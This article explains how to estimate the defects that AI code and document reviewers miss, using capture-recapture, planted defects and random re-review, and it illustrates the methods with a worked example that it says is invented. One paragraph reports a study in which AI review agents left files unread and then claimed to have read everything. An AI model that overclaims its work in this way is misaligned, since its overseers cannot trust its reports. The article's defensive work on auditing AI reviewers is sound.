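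*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Of the distinct errors found by two separate Opus reviews, about 52 percent appeared in both. For reviews by different models, the share was 37 to 46 percent. Together, two Opus reviews found 43 percent of the 150 planted errors, while an Opus review paired with one by a different model found 57 percent.

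This gain may come from the second model's ability rather than its difference from the first. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair. The records of the Opus reviews are also incomplete. Song excluded one run whose findings might not have been genuine model output and could not verify the others.

Even so, the overlaps give a rough idea of how an estimate would have turned out. If two reviewers find equally many errors and share a proportion J of the different ones they find, the Lincoln-Petersen formula becomes

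errors in all = different errors found × (1 + J)² / (4J)

The two Opus reviews found 64 different errors with an overlap (J) of 0.52, which gives a capture-recapture estimate of about 71 errors in total. The mixed pair found 85 with an overlap of about 0.41, which gives about 103. The second estimate is closer to the true total of 150, but it implies that about 18 errors remained undetected, when the actual number was 65. With 85 errors found, an overlap of about 20 percent would have given the correct total, but no pair of models had an overlap that small.

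### Errors that models share

Research on AI judges, which choose between answers rather than search for defects, suggests that shared errors are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to decide how pairs of sentences were related. For each of 1,000 pairs, the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

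effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

All nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent if the errors had been independent. With errors this correlated, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes.

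Choosing models from different developers lowered the average correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 for models from the same developer to 0.39. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation.

Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, since people often disagreed about the same sentences. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli cautioned that the correlation might differ in code review.

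The number of effective votes cannot go directly into a capture-recapture formula, but the correlation can show how large the error might be. Suppose two reviewers each find 50 of 100 defects. If their misses were independent, they would both find about 25 of the same defects. With a correlation of 0.4 between their misses, they share 35 and find 65 distinct defects in total. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 50 × 50 / 35, or about 71, so about 6 defects seem to remain when the actual number is 35.

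Other studies have found shared errors in quite different tasks:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. Pairs of models often chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
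- In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models graded work on which another kind of AI model had made 84 confident errors. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.
- *QuiLL* (2025) tested older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, on known security flaws. Most of the models recognized largely the same flaws, and none of them could explain certain others correctly.

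The result for more accurate models is the most relevant to current AI reviewers. If it also holds for code review, then as models improve, the overlap between two models' findings will become a worse guide to how many defects both missed.

In the grading study, the models may have made the same errors partly because they all read the same grading criteria. If the wording favoured one answer, they would all choose it even where the human grader had not. Reviewers who share a checklist could miss the same defects for the same reason, as the Claude models did with the flaws they had been told to leave out.

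A second reviewer can still be useful when reviewers share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of questions, compared with 91 percent for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98 percent.

The last of these figures describes a review better than a majority vote does, because only one reviewer has to find a defect for the team to learn about it. Someone then has to check each finding, since a combined list of the models' reports includes all their false findings. Several AI reviewers can therefore find many more defects than one and still give a misleading estimate of how many are left.

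### Two months of reviews by one team

*A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) reports data from a software team's ordinary work. The team had several models review its code separately between April and June 2026, and a person then combined the findings and decided which were real. The study covers 18 pieces of work with 154 confirmed defects. It used eight model versions from five developers, but only two to four reviewed each piece of work.

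| Number of reviewers who found the defect | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 87 | 43 | 10 | 14 |

More than half of the defects were singletons. Each model found between 47 and 64 percent of the confirmed defects in the work it reviewed, except for an older Gemini model that did much worse. These rates are probably too high, because a defect that every model missed had almost no chance of being on the list. Stone pointed this out but did not estimate how many such defects there were.

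The counts allow a rough calculation. Chao's original formula gives

154 + 87² / (2 × 43) = 242

or 88 undetected defects. The correction for a small number of reviewers multiplies the 88 by 1/2 for two reviewers and by 3/4 for four, which reduces the total to 198 or 220. On these figures, the models together found between 64 and 78 percent of the defects, and between 44 and 88 remained.

This calculation is only an illustration because the formula assumes that the same number of reviewers examined every piece of work. A defect on two lists was found by every reviewer if two models reviewed the work, but missed by half of them if four did. The published counts do not separate these cases.

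A second calculation avoids this problem by dividing the reviewers into two groups, OpenAI's models and other developers' models. An OpenAI model reviewed every piece of work. OpenAI's models found 91 of the 154 known defects, and the other models found 118, with 55 found by both groups. The Lincoln-Petersen formula gives 91 × 118 / 55, or about 195 defects in total, which leaves about 41 undetected. This estimate is close to the lower end of the first range, but the agreement is weak evidence because both calculations use the same findings.

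The estimates could be too high if some singletons were false. A Claude model from the same family as several of the reviewers drafted the decisions about which findings were real. People reviewed its drafts, but they checked only the most important claims against the code. If 10 of the 87 singletons were false, the estimated range would fall from 198–242 to 178–213.

Shared blind spots would instead make the estimate too low. In Snyk's October benchmark, the estimates for two AI reviewers were 12 and 21 below the true number of missed flaws. If the models in Stone's study also tended to miss the same defects, even 88 could be too low. The sizes of this error and the error from false singletons are both unknown, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

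Stone reported that later checks found severe defects the models had missed and that other missed defects reached users, but gave no count. Matching these defects to the 18 pieces of work and counting them would have given a minimum for the number the models missed.

The study also plots the share of confirmed defects found as models from more developers are added. Models from one developer found 34 percent on average, models from two found 57 percent, and models from all five found 100 percent. The curve reaches 100 percent because the list of confirmed defects consists almost entirely of what the models found, so it is not an estimate of completeness. The early part of the curve also depends on how much work each developer's models reviewed. The Gemini model found 6 defects, which is 4 percent of all 154 but 15 percent of the 39 in the work it reviewed.

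### Capture-recapture on AI audits and label errors

At least two other projects in 2026 applied capture-recapture to the findings of language models. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) briefly describes both. Hirashima's VSAT estimates how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is. It examines the application through several "lenses" and treats each as a separate reviewer.

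Reviews that use different lenses could vary more than repeated runs with the same instructions. But if each lens covers a different kind of flaw, the estimate would tend to be too high, as it does with specialists who have complementary skills. Flaws that the model cannot recognize through any lens would make the estimate too low. A test on applications with a known number of flaws would show which effect is larger.

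The other project, by Kansal, used several AI judges to estimate the number of wrong labels in a dataset. According to Theodoro, its intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than counting the errors the judges had found. An interval of 160 to 400 defects might well contain the true number in Stone's study, but it would do little to help a team that already knew of 154 decide whether to review the code again.

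## Tests against complete records of machine activity

Two studies from November 2026 tested capture-recapture against nearly complete computer records, so the researchers knew the true total more reliably than in the inspection experiments. One study estimated how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from every log, and the other estimated how often parts of a computer-checked proof refer to each other. Neither counted review errors, but an action that no log recorded resembles a defect that no reviewer found, and the same formula estimates both. However, logs often lose records because equipment fails, regardless of what the records contain, while reviewers mostly miss the defects that are hard to find.

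### Agent actions missing from every log

Theodoro built a test system in which two programs replayed recorded sessions of AI agents working through tickets. An action was any step that changed something in the system or sent data out. A central ledger counted every action, but the estimator did not use it. The estimator had three incomplete records instead:

- The programs that made the calls reported each one through a relay, which forwards log data. This log missed 19 percent of actions on average.
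- The receiving side kept an access log, which passed through a second relay. It missed 30 percent.
- The end state was whatever the actions had left in the system when the run was over, along with any messages sent out. It missed about 40 percent, because later actions had overwritten or undone earlier ones.

The first two are telemetry, the automatic reports that programs send about their own activity. In the main condition, Theodoro shut down both relays at the same time for 15 to 45 seconds of a run of about two minutes. Each run had between 316 and 353 actions, and about 7 percent of them appeared in none of the three records.

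Since one outage affected both telemetry logs, the estimator merged them into a single list and compared it with the end state. The result is a Lincoln-Petersen estimate. Adding up the actions in the 277 runs that Theodoro analysed gives this table:

| | In the end state | Not in the end state |
|---|---|---|
| **In at least one telemetry log** | 46,294 | 30,323 |
| **In neither telemetry log** | 9,223 | 6,252 |

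The formula estimates the fourth number from the first three as 30,323 × 9,223 / 46,294, or about 6,041. This is close to the true 6,252 because the end state contained almost the same share of the actions missing from both telemetry logs (59.6 percent) as of the other actions (60.4 percent).

Theodoro made a separate estimate for each run, and the median error was about 4 actions. Each estimate had a 95 percent interval, which was wider if the sessions in that run differed by more than chance would explain. Theodoro registered a criterion for success before the main runs. The share of intervals containing the true count had its own 95 percent confidence interval, and the lower end of that confidence interval had to be at least 90 percent. Also, fewer than 5 percent of the estimates could have intervals with no upper limit.

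The intervals contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs, or 97 percent (confidence interval 94.4 to 98.5 percent). All the intervals had an upper limit, so the method met the criterion, although Theodoro had predicted that it would not.

The plan called for 300 runs, but Theodoro excluded 23 before the analysis because they broke technical rules, for example when a call came too late. Most of the 23 happened around the time the laptop running the test went to sleep or was on battery power. If all 23 count as failures, the method succeeded in 269 of 300 runs, with a confidence interval of 85.7 to 92.6 percent, so it may or may not meet the 90 percent standard. Theodoro later scored the 20 excluded runs that had full records, and the method's interval contained the true count in 19 of them, so counting all 23 as failures seems too harsh.

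The runs also drew on the same 216 recorded sessions in different combinations, so they provide less evidence than 277 independent runs would. Theodoro could not rule out that the runs were dependent enough to bring the lower limit below 90 percent. The result also comes from only one test system.

### Two logs that failed together

When Theodoro applied Chapman's formula to the two telemetry logs alone, without the end state, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the same 277 runs. An average of 56 actions per run were missing from both logs, and the estimate was 54 too low on average, so it accounted for only about 2 of the missing actions. Outside the outage, the logs had recorded mostly the same actions, and this overlap made them look almost complete.

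Theodoro deliberately made the relays fail together, so the result does not apply to logs that fail independently. It is more relevant to two AI reviewers that tend to miss the same defects.

When the total is known, the odds ratio between two lists is the number of items missing from both divided by the formula's estimate of that number. It should be about 1 if the lists are independent. In Theodoro's runs, with the end state as one of the lists, the median odds ratio was 1.04, and half of the runs were between 0.83 and 1.29. For pairs of reviewers in Snyk's October benchmark, the ratio was about 2.7 for Claude Opus 5 with either GPT-5.6 Terra or Snyk Code, and about 53 for the two Claude models. Theodoro's good result therefore depended on the lists being nearly independent, and none of these pairs of reviewers was close to that.

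### Failures that left no sign in the output

In four earlier studies, Theodoro recorded live agents with complete logs, deleted log entries by simulation and estimated the total again many times. These studies used a log-linear model of the three records. When the simulation deleted entries independently and an exact identifier linked the remaining ones, the 95 percent intervals contained the true count about 95 percent of the time. Several changes reduced this coverage:

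| Change | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Matching records by what the action did, office tasks | 89.3% |
| Matching records by what the action did, infrastructure tasks | 40.1% |
| Many actions logged as a single call | 75.9% |
| Loss one fifth higher for actions the end state could not show | 18.7% |
| Twelve consecutive actions lost together | 55.9% |

Matching by effect sometimes paired records of two different actions that had the same effect, which created a false overlap. Software can automatically add an identifier to log entries, but two reviewers' comments about the same defect have no such identifier.

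In the third row of the table, the agent could run many actions in one script, which the logs recorded as a single call with the script's text. The agent ran 86 percent of its actions this way. In 99.5 percent of the simulations, the estimator still indicated that actions were missing, so a team could easily have believed it was working.

The most serious failure occurred when the telemetry logs were more likely to lose actions that the end state could not show. The end state then revealed too few of the lost actions, and the estimate was too low. Raising the loss of those actions by a tenth cut coverage to 64.7 percent, and raising it by a fifth cut coverage to 18.7 percent, while the intervals barely widened. With four fifths more loss, coverage recovered to 90.7 percent, but only because the average interval was about 1,900 actions wide instead of 39, which is too wide to be useful. The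 small increases were more misleading than the large one because their intervals were still narrow.

When the logs lost actions in blocks, the plain intervals were too narrow because the calculation counted 12 losses with one cause as 12 separate events. In a repeat of this simulation, widening the interval according to the differences between sessions restored coverage to 95.2 percent, but made the interval two and a half to three times as wide. When all three logs of a session shared the same loss rate, coverage with the wider interval was only about 50 percent in office tasks and 17 percent in infrastructure tasks.

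A team looking only at the estimates would not have noticed these failures, which supports the warning by Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues about untestable assumptions.

### Six conditions and their equivalents in a review

Theodoro concluded that the estimate is reliable only under six conditions, which a team has to check by examining how its records come about. Most of them have a fairly direct equivalent for reviewers:

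| Condition for agent logs | Equivalent for a review |
|---|---|
| No available counter numbers every action. | No complete list of the defects exists. |
| The team can match records exactly. | The team can tell which findings describe the same defect. |
| At least two logs list every kind of action individually, and no log loses a whole batch at once. | At least two reviewers check every part of the work for every type of defect and report each defect separately. |
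| One record is of a different kind. | One source finds defects in a different way. |
| Actions that the other logs lost are as visible in that record as the rest. | That source is as likely to find the defects the reviewers missed as the ones they found. |
| The interval allows for loss in blocks. | The interval allows for reviewers skipping whole files. |

The first condition rules out only cases where nobody needs an estimate. The others are harder for a review to meet, starting with the requirement that reviewers examine everything.

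AI reviewers often skip whole files. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked 12 models to review five sets of files containing planted defects. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread, and in more than half of those runs it claimed to have read everything. Agents reported a planted defect 83.2 percent of the time if they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8 percent of the time if they had not. A team should therefore check which files an agent opened instead of relying on what it says it read.

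If two reviewers skip files at random and independently, the estimate can still be right on average, but it needs a wider interval. The estimate is too low if they skip the same files, because the defects in those files are missing from both lists. Smyth and colleagues kept each set of files within the models' working memory, so length alone does not explain the skipping.

#### A source of a different kind

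The need for a source of a different kind has the clearest support of the six conditions, because Theodoro could compare the results with and without the end state in the same runs. Census statisticians have long had a similar problem. *The future of census coverage surveys* (2008) explains that people who are hard to count are also hard to survey, so a follow-up survey misses many of the people the census missed. Dividing the population into groups removes only a modest part of this error. Statisticians can instead compare the results with totals from administrative records, such as births, deaths and Medicare enrolments.

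An administrative list can also serve as a third list. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) reanalysed a study of Black men in cities, a group that the 1990 US census and its follow-up survey were both thought to undercount. The study had added an administrative list to these two, which helped to assess how strongly the census and the survey depended on each other.

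For code written by an agent, the different source could be tests that run the program or records of failures in use. A second language model reading the same files is a poor substitute. As the fifth condition shows, a different source is not enough on its own. Snyk Code is not a language model, but pairing it with Opus still gave an estimate that was too low.

Even in Theodoro's system, the end state showed only 44 percent of the actions from the first fifth of a session, compared with 81 percent of those from the last fifth, because later work had overwritten earlier work. The estimates were accurate partly because the sessions started at different times, so each outage hit some sessions early and others late. If the logs had lost only the first fifth of every session, the estimate would have been too low by about 0.3 actions for each lost action.

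Thoroughly checking a random sample of the work satisfies the fifth condition by design. According to Chang and Zhang, the sample size needed for a given accuracy does not grow with the number of agents. The check can also show whether the agents' finds violate the positive dependence that Chang and Zhang assume for their limit on missed items.

### References within a very large proof

The second study concerned a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on November 20, 2026. An AI system wrote most of the proof's 17 million lines for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

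Volunteers then began to shorten it by deleting declarations (named definitions and intermediate results) that seemed unused. One of the study's researchers deleted eight after a text search missed some of their uses. This broke part of the proof, and six had to be restored.

Takamatsu and colleagues tested such text searches against an index built from the compiled files, in which Lean has already worked out which declaration each name refers to. In a random sample of 1,000 files, the index listed 74,660 uses of declarations from other files, counting each declaration once per file that used it.

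| | Simple search | Search that also interpreted naming rules |
|---|---|---|
| Uses reported | 14,704 | 38,572 |
| Correct | 12,025 | 33,711 |
| Precision | 81.8% | 87.4% |
| Share of all uses found | 16% | 45% |
| Lincoln-Petersen estimate | 91,293 | 85,426 |
| Estimate divided by true total | 1.22 | 1.14 |

An estimate only 22 percent too high looks impressive for a search that found 16 percent of the uses. But the compiled index was both the first list and the true total. If the index contains C uses and the search reports T, of which M are correct, then

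estimate / true total = (C × T / M) / C = T / M = 1 / precision

The share of uses found cancels out of the formula, so 81.8 percent precision had to give 1.22 and 87.4 percent had to give 1.14. A search that found a single use and reported nothing false would have produced exactly the right total, because it was already in the formula. Takamatsu and colleagues acknowledged that this was not an independent test of the method with two incomplete lists. Theodoro's test was independent because none of the three records contained the answer.

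The comparison is another example of a failure that the output does not reveal. The usual 95 percent interval for the simple search, 90,654 to 91,930, is narrow but far above the true 74,660, because it allows for chance variation but not for false matches.

An independent test would compare two text searches and use the compiled index only to score the result. Takamatsu and colleagues left this for future work. Both searches would miss some uses because Lean creates them during compilation and their names never appear in the text. The better search missed 40,949 of the 74,660 uses, but the researchers did not determine how many of the missed uses appeared in the text. Code reviewers face a similar limit when a defect depends on something outside the files, such as the server's configuration.

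The compiled index was not quite complete either, because Lean can use some declarations to simplify a step without leaving a reference in the compiled proof. Trial deletions of seemingly unused declarations broke other parts of a later version, so Takamatsu and colleagues recommended rebuilding the affected files before proposing any deletion.

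## A worked estimate for a team that reviews agent work

A team that reviews code from AI agents has no compiled index to score its reviewers against. It can still plant some defects, review a sample of the accepted changes a second time, and record the defects that turn up later. The month described here is invented, but a real team would do the same calculations.

### An invented month

AI agents submit 1,000 code changes, each with at most one defect. The reviewers find 140 natural defects, confirm that all of them are real, and accept the other 860 changes. The team has also added 40 changes to the queue, each with one planted defect, and the reviewers catch 28 of those defects.

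The detection rate on planted defects is 28/40, or 70 percent. Mills's formula gives 140 / 0.70 = 200 natural defects, so the reviewers missed 60. With only 40 planted defects, the detection rate could plausibly be from 55 to 82 percent (Wilson's 95 percent interval), so the number of missed defects could be from about 31 to 117.

If reviewers are half as likely to find a natural defect as a planted one, they caught 35 percent of the natural defects. The total is then 400, and they missed 260, which is far outside the interval.

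The count of 140 finds is not enough to tell which estimate is right, because 200 defects caught at 70 percent and 400 caught at 35 percent both give 140.

### Reviewing a random sample again

To learn more without making assumptions about its reviewers, the team has to look at changes the reviewers accepted. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* for any process that selects items from a larger collection. By their argument, if all 860 accepted changes in the invented month were defective, the team would still have the same information about the 140 rejected changes, so no calculation from those changes alone could rule out that possibility.

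Suppose the team draws 100 of the 860 accepted changes at random and asks experienced engineers to review them slowly. They find 6 defects. Scaling up gives 860 × 6/100, or about 52 missed defects, and the hypergeometric formula gives a 95 percent interval of 21 to 105.

Random selection makes the sample representative because every accepted change has the same chance of entering it, 100 in 860. A subtle defect is as likely to be in the sample as an obvious one. If the reviewers chose the changes themselves, for example by picking ones that looked suspicious, they could not scale up the result in this way.

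The engineers will miss some defects too. If they catch 80 percent, the estimate rises to 52/0.8, or about 65. The 80 percent must be their detection rate for defects that the first reviewers missed, which are probably harder to find than average. A second AI model reading the same files might make the same errors as the first reviewer and find very few of these defects.

The team can test this by taking the 12 planted changes that the first reviewers accepted, mixing them into the engineers' batch, and counting them separately. If the engineers catch 10 of the 12, their catch rate is 83 percent, although the interval runs from 55 to 95 percent.

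| Evidence | Assumption | Defects missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 of 40 planted defects caught | Natural defects equally findable | 60 | 31–117 |
| 28 of 40 planted defects caught | Natural defects half as findable | 260 | 202–373 |
| 6 defects in 100 accepted changes | Second review catches everything | 52 | 21–105 |
| 6 defects in 100 accepted changes | Second review catches 80% | 65 | 26–131 |

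The second review also checks the planting estimate. If the first reviewers had missed 260 defects, the sample would have contained about 30 of them, and the engineers would have found only one in five. Careful engineers are unlikely to miss that many, so that month's planted defects were probably not twice as easy to find as the natural ones.

With so few defects found, false alarms make a large difference. If the engineers wrongly flag 2 percent of clean changes, about 2 of the 6 reported defects are not real. The team should confirm each defect, for example with a test that fails because of it.

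If the team studies the six misses to improve its AI reviewer's instructions, it needs a new sample to measure the improved reviewer. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari stress that a sample used to design a procedure cannot also be used to certify it.

### Rare and severe defects

A random sample can easily contain no severe defects even if some got through. If 3 of the 860 accepted changes have a severe security flaw, there is a 69 percent chance that a sample of 100 includes none of them. Even if the engineers never miss a severe flaw, after finding none in the sample they can be 95 percent confident only that at most 23 of the 860 changes have one.

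To show that there are fewer than 10 severe flaws, the team would have to review about 220 changes and find none. In general, the number of reviews needed is roughly proportional to the number of accepted changes divided by the number of missed defects the team wants to rule out. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that using earlier results to choose which change to inspect next cannot improve on this proportion.

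A team that knows where severe defects are likely can improve its estimate by sampling those places more heavily. Suppose 60 of the accepted changes affect payments or permissions. The engineers review all 60, plus a random 40 of the other 800, and find 5 defects in the 60 and 1 in the 40. The estimate is 5 + 800 × 1/40 = 25 missed defects. Treating the 100 changes as a single random sample would wrongly give 52.

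*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) used this kind of weighting on an AI system's answers based on European heart-disease guidelines. An AI verifier had accepted 14,274 claims in the answers. Experts checked 100 of these and found 5 wrong. The sample included extra claims that a second AI judge disputed, and 27.3 percent of those were wrong, compared with 2.2 percent of the randomly chosen ones. Weighting the two groups correctly gave an estimate of 452 wrong claims in all, with an interval of 95 to 963. Applying the sample's 5 percent error rate to all the accepted claims would give about 714.

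The second judge's objections were therefore a good guide to where the errors were. The experts still needed to check the randomly chosen claims, because two of the five errors appear to have been in claims the second judge had not disputed.

### Correcting for misses and false alarms

So far, people have confirmed every defect the reviewers reported. A team that uses an AI reviewer on thousands of changes may know only how many changes it flagged. That number includes false alarms and leaves out the defects the reviewer missed.

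Labelled cases, for which the team already knows the right answer, can correct for both errors. The correction uses the reviewer's detection rate, which statisticians call sensitivity, and its specificity, the share of clean changes that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

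share defective = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the AI reviewer flags 180 of the month's 1,000 changes. In the labelled cases, it flags 28 of 40 defective changes and 5 of 100 clean ones, so its sensitivity is 70 percent and its specificity is 95 percent. The formula gives (0.18 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.20, or 200 defective changes. The reviewer would have flagged 140 of these and 40 of the 800 clean changes, for a total of 180.

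The uncorrected 18 percent happens to be close to 20 percent because the false alarms offset most of the misses. If only 5 percent of the next month's changes were defective, the reviewer would flag about 8 percent. Defects would have fallen by three quarters, but flags by only a little more than half.

If people check every flag and discard the false alarms, specificity is effectively 100 percent. The formula then divides the share of confirmed defects by the sensitivity, which is Mills's calculation.

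The interval formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a range of 116 to 280 defective changes. Much of this uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, because an error of one percentage point adds or removes 8 false alarms among 800 clean changes. If the team labelled 400 clean changes instead of 100, and the reviewer again flagged 5 percent of them, the range would narrow to 145 to 273. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few cases of each kind first, then using the results to decide which kind to label more of.

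The labelled set doesn't need the same proportion of defective changes as the month's work, because the team measures the two rates separately. But its defects must be as hard to find as the natural ones.

### Defects reported after release

Suppose that over the next three months, users and developers report 35 defects that the team traces to changes accepted in the invented month. Together with the 6 that the engineers found and fixed earlier, that makes at least 41 defects that the first reviewers missed. This rules out the part of any interval below 41, but it doesn't rule out 260, because many defects may never cause a noticeable failure.

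The reports can also show what the second review missed. If 2 of the 35 defects were in changes that the engineers had passed, the random sample contained at least 8 defects. That means the engineers caught at most 75 percent of them, and the estimate of missed defects rises to at least 860 × 8/100, or about 69.

To use reports this way, the team has to know which change caused each defect. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for fixes to 4,505 changes by AI agents in popular open-source projects. Within 30 days, 22.9 percent of the changes were followed by a bug fix that edited at least one of the same files. After people and an AI judge checked whether these fixes corrected the original change, the figure was 4.5 percent.

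Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. The researchers treat 4.5 percent as a minimum because they could not count later fixes or fixes in other files. At that rate, the 860 accepted changes would contain about 39 defects.

Counting bug fixes alone can be misleading. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a company where code authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to make a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change than after other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to follow it with a new feature. These authors were busier in general, and the study found no clear sign that they spent an unusual share of their time on fixes.

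Defects reported after release are especially useful for testing AI reviewers. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects and asked AI agents to review the changes that had introduced them. The best, Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was accepted, but only 64.2 percent of those that people discovered afterwards. (These rates count only each review's first five comments.)

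The hypothetical team could make the same kind of error if it measured its detection rate only on defects its reviewers had already caught. Dividing the 140 detected defects by 79.6 percent implies 36 missed defects, while dividing by 64.2 percent implies 78.

### Running a planting programme

#### Secrecy and safety

One or two people outside the review team should write the planted defects and keep a list of them. They should submit the altered changes through the same account as the agents' ordinary work, with similar descriptions. They must keep the list outside the code repository, which AI reviewers can search. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, agents usually began by looking at the change and the project's history. The researchers had removed all later history so that the agents could not find the eventual fix.

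Including a few clean changes, prepared the same way as the defective ones, would show whether reviewers are reacting to the defects or to something else about the planted changes. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) included 5 clean changes and 25 defective ones in a test on copies of open-source projects. For each defect, the researchers wrote an automatic check in advance and confirmed that it detected the defect in the altered code but not in the original.

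Keeping planted defects out of production is harder in live work. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri suggested submitting such changes for review but never merging them. In the invented month, however, the reviewers approve 12 of them, and approval may trigger an automatic merge. The people with the list therefore need a block that stops these changes whatever the reviewers decide, and stops every merge if it cannot read the list. Running the automatic checks before each release would add a second barrier. The team should also close planted changes soon after review, before another agent copies code from them.

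Human reviewers should know that the programme exists, because otherwise the first planted defect they find may look like sabotage, but they should not know when one is coming. After each review, they should learn which defects were planted so that nobody spends time repairing code that the team will discard. Threat image projection in airports suggests that planting can make people more attentive, so a small, steady number of planted defects is better than a burst once a quarter. An AI reviewer should get the same instructions as in ordinary work, with no mention of planting.

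#### Matching the agent's mistakes

The team's own records are the best source of realistic defects, but the 140 defects found include too many of the kinds that are easy to catch. The team can use the second review to correct the mix. Suppose 20 of the 140, or 14 percent, came from the agent misunderstanding the task. If 3 of the 6 defects in the random sample were also of this type, they would represent about 26 missed defects. Misunderstandings would then make up 46 of an estimated 192 defects, or 24 percent. The team should therefore plant about 10 of them among its 40 defects instead of 6, though an adjustment based on three defects is very rough.

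The seeded defects should also match real ones in how much a reviewer has to know to see them. Yang and colleagues found that the odds of an agent finding a bug were 2.6 times as high if the bug was visible in the change itself. Such bugs made up 46 percent of the open-source set but 23 percent of a second set from two large company repositories. Someone who plants defects by altering a line or two could easily produce too many of this kind.

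#### Review time

The 40 planted changes add 4 percent to the number of reviews. If an ordinary review takes 20 minutes and preparing a planted defect takes an hour (both invented figures), planting takes about 53 hours a month, most of it preparation. A second review of 100 changes at 40 minutes each takes 67 hours. Second reviews also remove natural defects from the product, which planting does not.

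AI reviews are far cheaper. In Yang and colleagues' tests, each Claude Opus 5 review cost $2.97 and took just under 10 minutes, so reviewing all 40 planted changes would cost about $119. Preparing the defects would cost the same as before.

#### When the rate goes out of date

Combining results from several months of planted defects gives a more precise detection rate. If reviewers caught 84 of 120 planted defects over three months, the interval would narrow from 55–82 percent to 61–77 percent. But the combined rate is useful only if the reviewers and the work have stayed much the same.

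A detection rate measured for an AI reviewer may not stay accurate for long. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the rate rose from 47.7 percent with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 71.9 percent with Opus 5 in July. With some other changes of model, the overall rate improved but the new reviewer missed bugs that the old one had found. A new version of the agent that writes the code can also change which mistakes there are to find.

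A change in the mix of tasks can have the same effect. Yang and colleagues found that the odds of detecting a bug were about half as high in changes meant to fix bugs as in new features. Suppose the invented team's reviewers catch 80 percent of defects in features and 50 percent in bug fixes, and two thirds of the defects are in features. They catch 70 percent overall. If two thirds of the next month's defects are in bug fixes, the overall rate falls to 60 percent. With 200 defects that month, the reviewers would find 120 and miss 80, but the team would estimate that they missed 51 if it still used the 70 percent rate.

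Forty planted defects a month are too few to reliably detect a fall in the rate from 70 to 60 percent. That would take about 350 in each month. The team should therefore start a new count whenever the model, the instructions or the mix of tasks changes substantially, without waiting for the rate to fall.

### Reports and analyses

A failing test can often settle whether a finding in code is a defect, but the team still has to decide what counts as one. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used an automatic scanner to examine 1,210 accepted bug fixes by AI agents. Most of the new problems were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain. Bugs were less common but often severe. Counting code smells as defects would give a much larger total with a quite different meaning.

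Reviewers may disagree about individual sentences in a written report. The experts who checked claims in AI-written news reports for *NewsBench* (2026) had an agreement score of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One claim was that most states openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably differ over whether the evidence supported "most".

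The researchers also re-examined more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and experts had marked true. In 60 percent of these cases, either the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. If the researchers had treated the experts' first answers as the truth, they would have counted all of the judge's objections as false alarms.

Disagreement of this kind can affect an estimate as much as sampling error can. Suppose the team reviews 100 of 860 accepted reports, and one expert finds serious errors in 4 of them while another finds them in 9. The estimates for all 860 are then 34 and 77 defective reports. A larger sample would make each estimate more precise but would not reduce the disagreement between the experts.

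Reviewers agree more often on narrower questions. For *DealsFlow* (2026), two reviewers checked whether sources supported the 240 cited claims in a set of AI-written investment reports, and they agreed on 223. They also found 9 important issues that the reports had left out. A random sample of claims can't include omissions, so a team that wants to count them has to sample whole reports and check those against the original material.

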